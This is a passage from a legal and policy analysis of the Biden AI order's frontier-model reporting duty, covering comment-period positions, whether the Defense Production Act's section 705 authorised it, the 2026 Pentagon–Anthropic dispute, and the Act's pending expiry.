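BIS estimated that the survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce divided this by 15, BIS's upper estimate of the number of companies, and described the result, 333 hours, as the most that BIS expected any company to spend. But 333 hours is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

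The Chamber, SIIA and CCIA all argued that BIS had underestimated the burden, "vastly" so in CCIA's view. The Chamber explained that a report would need input from the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, modelling, red-teaming, business forecasts and legal advice. That is plausible, but none of the three offered its own figure. Even if the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, 3,330 hours is less than two full-time employees work in a year, which a company able to train such a model could easily afford. Bullock also thought the burden was light, describing the duty as little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That description fits the notices better than the open-ended questions that would follow them.

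All three groups wanted less frequent reports. The Chamber asked for annual reporting, while the other two would accept reports every six or twelve months. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions, and a simple affirmation for models and clusters already reported. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to respond, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting as such.

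Reporting every six months would have given the government only slightly less advance warning, because each notice already covered the next six months. Annual reporting would have reduced that warning much more unless BIS also lengthened the period each notice covered. A company filing each January could plan a run for August, finish it by November and not report it until the following January.

The safety groups were worried about more than planned runs. MIRI wanted companies to report significant unanticipated developments as they arose, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for the same in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, proposed that companies disclose unforeseen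 dual-use capabilities within a week of discovery. BIS could have combined this deadline with the six-monthly schedule that Anthropic wanted, and got urgent news sooner with less routine paperwork.

The two sides were further apart on how much detail to report. SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to collect only essential data, partly because large volumes of material would be hard to review. Chaudhry wanted raw data, anomalous results and anonymised profiles of the testers, with their expertise and conflicts of interest. His case for detail is strong where a single success could be catastrophic. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get useful help with a pathogen and three succeed, the average success rate is 0.3 per cent, but officials need to see the three. Sending them would also put dangerous instructions on a government server, which adds to the security problem. If a company could not share raw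 data, Chaudhry proposed that it report the range and distribution of results, which would reveal the rare successes without the instructions.

Chaudhry and IAPS both wanted employees to be able to report directly to BIS. Section 4.2 relied on each company's own account of its tests, so officials would otherwise have had little way to spot a misleading one. IAPS also proposed that BIS share safety-critical information with other entities. Section 705(d) would restrict sharing outside the government, and companies might answer open-ended questions less candidly if they expected BIS to share their answers.

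ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) pointed out that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model built collaboratively, which makes it hard to report on the ownership and security of its weights. But a well-funded organisation would almost always have paid for a training run above 10^26 operations, and it could report on the weights until it published them.

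## Whether the Defense Production Act authorised the duty

Biden could make companies report only if the DPA gave him that power. The government's case that it did has four premises:

1. Section 705 lets the president obtain information that he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including for studies of the industrial base.
2. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and critical infrastructure.
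3. Information about frontier AI models bears on national defense in that sense.
4. A reporting duty with no end date is a permitted way to collect it.

Critics mostly accepted that section 705 is broad, but they disputed the Act's purpose, whether the reports were closely enough related to it, and whether a power that BIS had used for one-off surveys could support permanent reporting.

### The wording of the Act

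Under section 705(a), the president may gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make people keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power also covers studies of how well US industry can support the national defense, under a sentence of the section that BIS quoted in the Federal Register.

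The information therefore has to serve some function of this Act. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to put certain contracts first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III funds new industrial capacity through subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. Title VII contains other powers, including section 705. That section clearly covers a president asking a chip maker about its output before deciding on a subsidy, but it probably doesn't cover asking social media companies how they moderate posts, unless he can connect the question to the Act's purposes.

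Those purposes depend on the definition of "national defense". *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, gives it in full. The definition covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the federal disaster relief law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure means physical or "cyber-based" systems and assets whose loss or degradation would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health.

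Congress added most of this definition after 1950, when "national defense" meant only military and atomic energy operations. It added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute complains that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That may be a good reason to narrow the Act, but Congress itself enacted much of the expansion, and a court would have to apply the expanded definition.

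### How BIS connected AI models to national defense

In its 2024 proposal, BIS quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of "national defense". It left out the words on protecting critical infrastructure, which would have supported the broadest reading of its authority, and argued mainly from the needs of defense manufacturers.

BIS first pointed to products that already use AI, including military vehicles, missile launchers, devices that intercept signals, and software that detects cyberattacks. It reasoned that dual-use foundation models could let these products work in more environments and respond better to unexpected signals. Other countries are trying to build such models into their defenses, so BIS concluded that American manufacturers would need them too. Its planned uses for the reports reflect four concerns: whether manufacturers could get such models, whether an unreliable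 model might cause a fatal accident in a weapon, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate a model inside a military system, and whether foreign adversaries or terrorists could use models to develop weapons.

Any careful buyer of military equipment would share the first three concerns, and they fit the Act well. Hostile use is less obviously a question about industrial capacity, because a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen may still work well in a radar. BIS answered that the results would show whether the government should invest in industry to counter the danger. It could also have relied on the Act's reference to homeland security. Still, the hostile-use reason depends more than the others on a broad reading of the Act, and it supports most of the red-team reporting.

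### The objection that the Act is about goods and emergencies

Mehra argues that presidents have used the DPA to produce, stockpile or prioritise tangible goods, usually in a crisis. Truman and Eisenhower used it for defense contracts and minerals, Ford for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump for ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. She writes that AI is not in short supply, since its market earned more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. Biden was seeking "abstract knowledge" about a technology, and she thinks he wanted it to prepare for future regulation.

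Three witnesses made a related argument at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on White House overreach on AI in March 2024. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute criticised Biden for stretching a defense production law to regulate a general-purpose technology without Congress. Another critic, quoted in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, said the law was about production, "not restriction".

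That last version of the argument does not apply to the reporting duty, which did not restrict anything. The argument about tangible goods is better, but it rests on confusing the Act's main powers with section 705, which deals only with information. A study of industrial capability produces knowledge, not goods. It also doesn't need a shortage to justify it, because officials often commission such a study to find out whether there is one. Nor has the Act ever been only about moving physical goods. Mehra's own history includes Carter's funding of research into synthetic fuels and Reagan's of research into microelectronics, and she notes that Title VII contains the power to block foreign takeovers of American firms.

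The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, told BIS that the DPA is an "emergency" statute, not suited to ordinary times or to purposes not directly related to defense production. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as representative of the early criticism. He also notes that President George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business owners and workers.

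But section 705 doesn't require the president to declare an emergency. Elsewhere the Act tasks the president with securing critical components and technology for defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", which Mehra herself quotes. Bush's remark shows that the peacetime use of section 705 worried a president long before anyone proposed using it for AI. It also shows that he thought the section could be used in peacetime, since otherwise he would have had nothing to object to.

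Bullock replies that presidents of both parties have for decades used the DPA for purposes not directly related to defense production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and stopping Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor firms. These examples show how broadly presidents have read "national defense", but neither involved section 705. Past practice is also weak evidence of legality if nobody challenged it in court. Mehra thinks Trump exceeded his authority under the Act by using it to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020, and that Biden did the same by using it to speed up baby formula production in 2022.

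The better precedent is BIS's 1994 study of the American AI industry. It shows that BIS treated AI as part of the industrial base almost thirty years before Biden's order, but the study was a single assessment that ended with a report.

### The nexus requirement

Even a president with wide discretion has to show some connection, or nexus, between his order and the statute's purpose. Mehra takes this requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington about the Procurement Act, which covers government purchasing. President Clinton had used that Act to stop federal contractors from permanently replacing workers on strike. In her view, a president who relies on the DPA must likewise show how the disclosures he demands help to secure critical goods and services, and a general benefit to the country isn't enough.

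The requirement is reasonable, but *Reich* supports it less than she suggests. The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because it lacked a nexus. The test came from the earlier *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the same court upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors on the theory that they would lower the government's costs. That connection is fairly loose, and BIS's account of why weapons makers need reliable models seems to show a closer one.

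A court would still have decided for itself what "national defense" means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. It also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion expressly, with words such as "appropriate". Section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion", so judges would probably have left the president considerable freedom to choose what information to collect.

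Mehra also cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The case confirms that judges will not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. But Truman had no statutory authority for the seizure, and his lawyers conceded that he had not met the conditions for taking property under the laws then in force, including the DPA. Biden did claim a statutory power, so the dispute would have been about the scope of that power.

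### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly grant an agency any power of great economic and political significance, and courts will not infer one from vague or general words. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

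Mehra suggests that judges might treat section 4.2 the same way. She says she has no figure for its cost, but expects companies to need specialist staff and thinks compliance could delay their products. She cites the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024 as evidence of political significance. She acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders. That would not have ruled out applying it here, because the permanent duty was to be a BIS regulation.

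The major questions doctrine is hard to apply to section 4.2 because, although those state bills show that regulating AI is a major question, the section only required reports. Even if BIS far underestimated the burden, the cost would be tiny compared with that of reorganising the power grid. Congress also expressly granted the power to require reports. The doctrine would be a much greater threat to an attempt to license AI models under the DPA.

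### What the order gave as the purpose

Mehra's claim that the duty lacked a nexus depends heavily on her view of its purpose. She writes that Biden imposed the reporting requirements to ensure that AI was developed ethically and complied with the law, to help Americans recognise AI-generated content, and to reduce harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias and worker displacement. She would have had a strong case if those had been the aims of section 4.2.

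Her quotations come from parts of the order other than section 4.2(a), which contains the reporting duty. The passage on fraud, bias and workers is in section 1, which explains why Biden wanted a policy on AI. Those on ethical development and labelling are in section 2, which lists principles for the whole government. The stated purpose of section 4.2(a) is "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. None of the section's reporting items mentions discrimination, jobs or labels.

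Part of her argument still holds after this correction. The word "including" implies that Biden also had purposes outside national defense, and section 705 could not have authorised a question that served only those purposes. The catch-all item in BIS's proposal would have been open to challenge whenever officials used it to ask about something remote from defense. A court could then have rejected that question and left the rest of the duty in place.

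Mehra also accepts that a differently framed order could be lawful. She thinks courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her list of suitable measures includes making developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is more than section 4.2 required. This is hard to reconcile with her view that the Act is confined to tangible goods.

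### The objection to indefinite reporting

BIS had little precedent for a reporting duty with no end date. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, BIS had mostly used section 705 for industrial base assessments, which describe an industry at one point in time. The memorandum finds the public arguments against section 4.2 legally dubious. But it also calls indefinite reporting unusual and the peacetime use of section 705 "aggressive", with potentially troubling implications for executive overreach.

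Bullock answers that nothing in the DPA prevents a survey from being continuous. The wording mostly supports him. The president may act "by regulation", which normally means a standing rule, and may require "reports" and the keeping of records, both of which suit a continuing duty. The DPA says the power "includes" industry studies, which doesn't limit it to them, although the mention of studies might suggest a project with a beginning and an end.

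BIS called its plan an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry, which would have been a fair description as long as officials actually assessed the industry. If they had kept collecting reports without using them for a decision under the Act, the scheme would have looked increasingly like general supervision of AI companies, and its legal basis would have grown weaker.

In a 2021 paper quoted by Bullock, James Baker, a former federal judge, wrote that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", but predicted that using it on private AI research would meet with "challenge and controversy". Section 4.2 was probably lawful, at least in its core. The reports on training plans and security had the firmest legal basis, while those on self-replication and other dangers remote from military supply had a weaker one.

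### Why no court ruled

A person who sues the federal government has to show that its action injures them, so the Americans for Prosperity Foundation could not have sued merely because it thought the duty unlawful. A company that had to report could have challenged a final rule, or refused to answer a survey and disputed BIS's authority when the government tried to compel an answer. A trade association could probably have sued on behalf of a member that had to report.

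No company is known to have challenged the duty in court. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written after the January 2024 survey went out, records that nobody had filed a lawsuit. In October 2024 Bullock judged a lawsuit unlikely, because the leading developers had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily and had asked BIS only for changes to the details. OpenAI came closest to raising a legal point when it asked BIS to limit how it used the answers. The request repeated the order's statement of purpose and would have held BIS to that purpose.

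Developers also had practical reasons not to sue. Answering the questions cost much less than a lawsuit, and they had some incentive to stay on good terms with BIS, which also runs the export controls on advanced chips. Trump revoked the order before BIS had issued a final rule to challenge. No court is known to have ruled on whether section 705 authorised the duty.

### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

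Critics had worried that Biden's order would make it easier for later presidents to use the DPA against AI companies. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this concern in February 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses and gave it until 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the DPA to force it to comply.

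Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a security risk and the other that its model was essential to national security. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the DPA. Anthropic sued over the designation, but the designation rested on procurement law, so the lawsuit did not test the DPA either.

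Forcing a company to supply a model on the government's terms would have fallen under Title I, not section 705. Title I lets the government give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to fulfil it before unrated work. During the pandemic, agencies used these ratings to get masks and ventilators made on a government timetable. It is doubtful that the same power could make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were terms of sale, and that a Claude model without them was a product it did not sell. Hegseth might instead have used Title I's power to allocate materials and services, but according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* no president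 has used that power since the Cold War, perhaps because its legitimate scope is uncertain.

Section 705 would not have helped Hegseth, because it lets the government demand records of how Anthropic restricts its models, but not a change to the restrictions. It shares a definition of "national defense" with Title I, so a court that accepted frontier models as relevant for reporting would find it harder to call them irrelevant under Title I. But Hegseth hardly needed Biden's precedent, because the military was already using Claude and supplying the armed forces is the oldest purpose of the Act. His demand was closer to that purpose than Biden's reporting duty was, and it was also far more intrusive.

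### Whether section 705 could support the duty today

Section 705 of the DPA is among the provisions that expire unless Congress renews them. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changed that date to 11 December 2026 and made no other change to the Act. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it took effect when the president signed it on 2 September. Section 705 was therefore still in force on 5 December.

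A longer renewal was pending in the House. U.S. Congress' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), known as the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, dates from 25 February, and a House committee later replaced its text. The bill had evidently not become law by September, since Congress still had to extend the old expiry date. No later enactment is known.

The current administration has kept using the Act. Trump invoked it in October 2026 after determining that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The Act's definition of national defense names energy production, so this was an easier case than AI. BIS also still surveys industry. In November, it and the Pentagon announced a traditional study, with a defined subject and a clear military use, that would survey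 about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America.

While section 705 remains in force, BIS could probably send AI developers another survey on the same legal basis as the one in January 2024. It could also propose a new rule requiring regular reports, which would be legally safer if it tied each question to a decision under the Act and set a date for reviewing the scheme. If Congress lets the Act expire on 11 December, BIS will lose the power to compel new answers under section 705. Even if BIS had issued a final rule in 2025, the reporting duty would have lasted only as long as Congress kept extending the Act.
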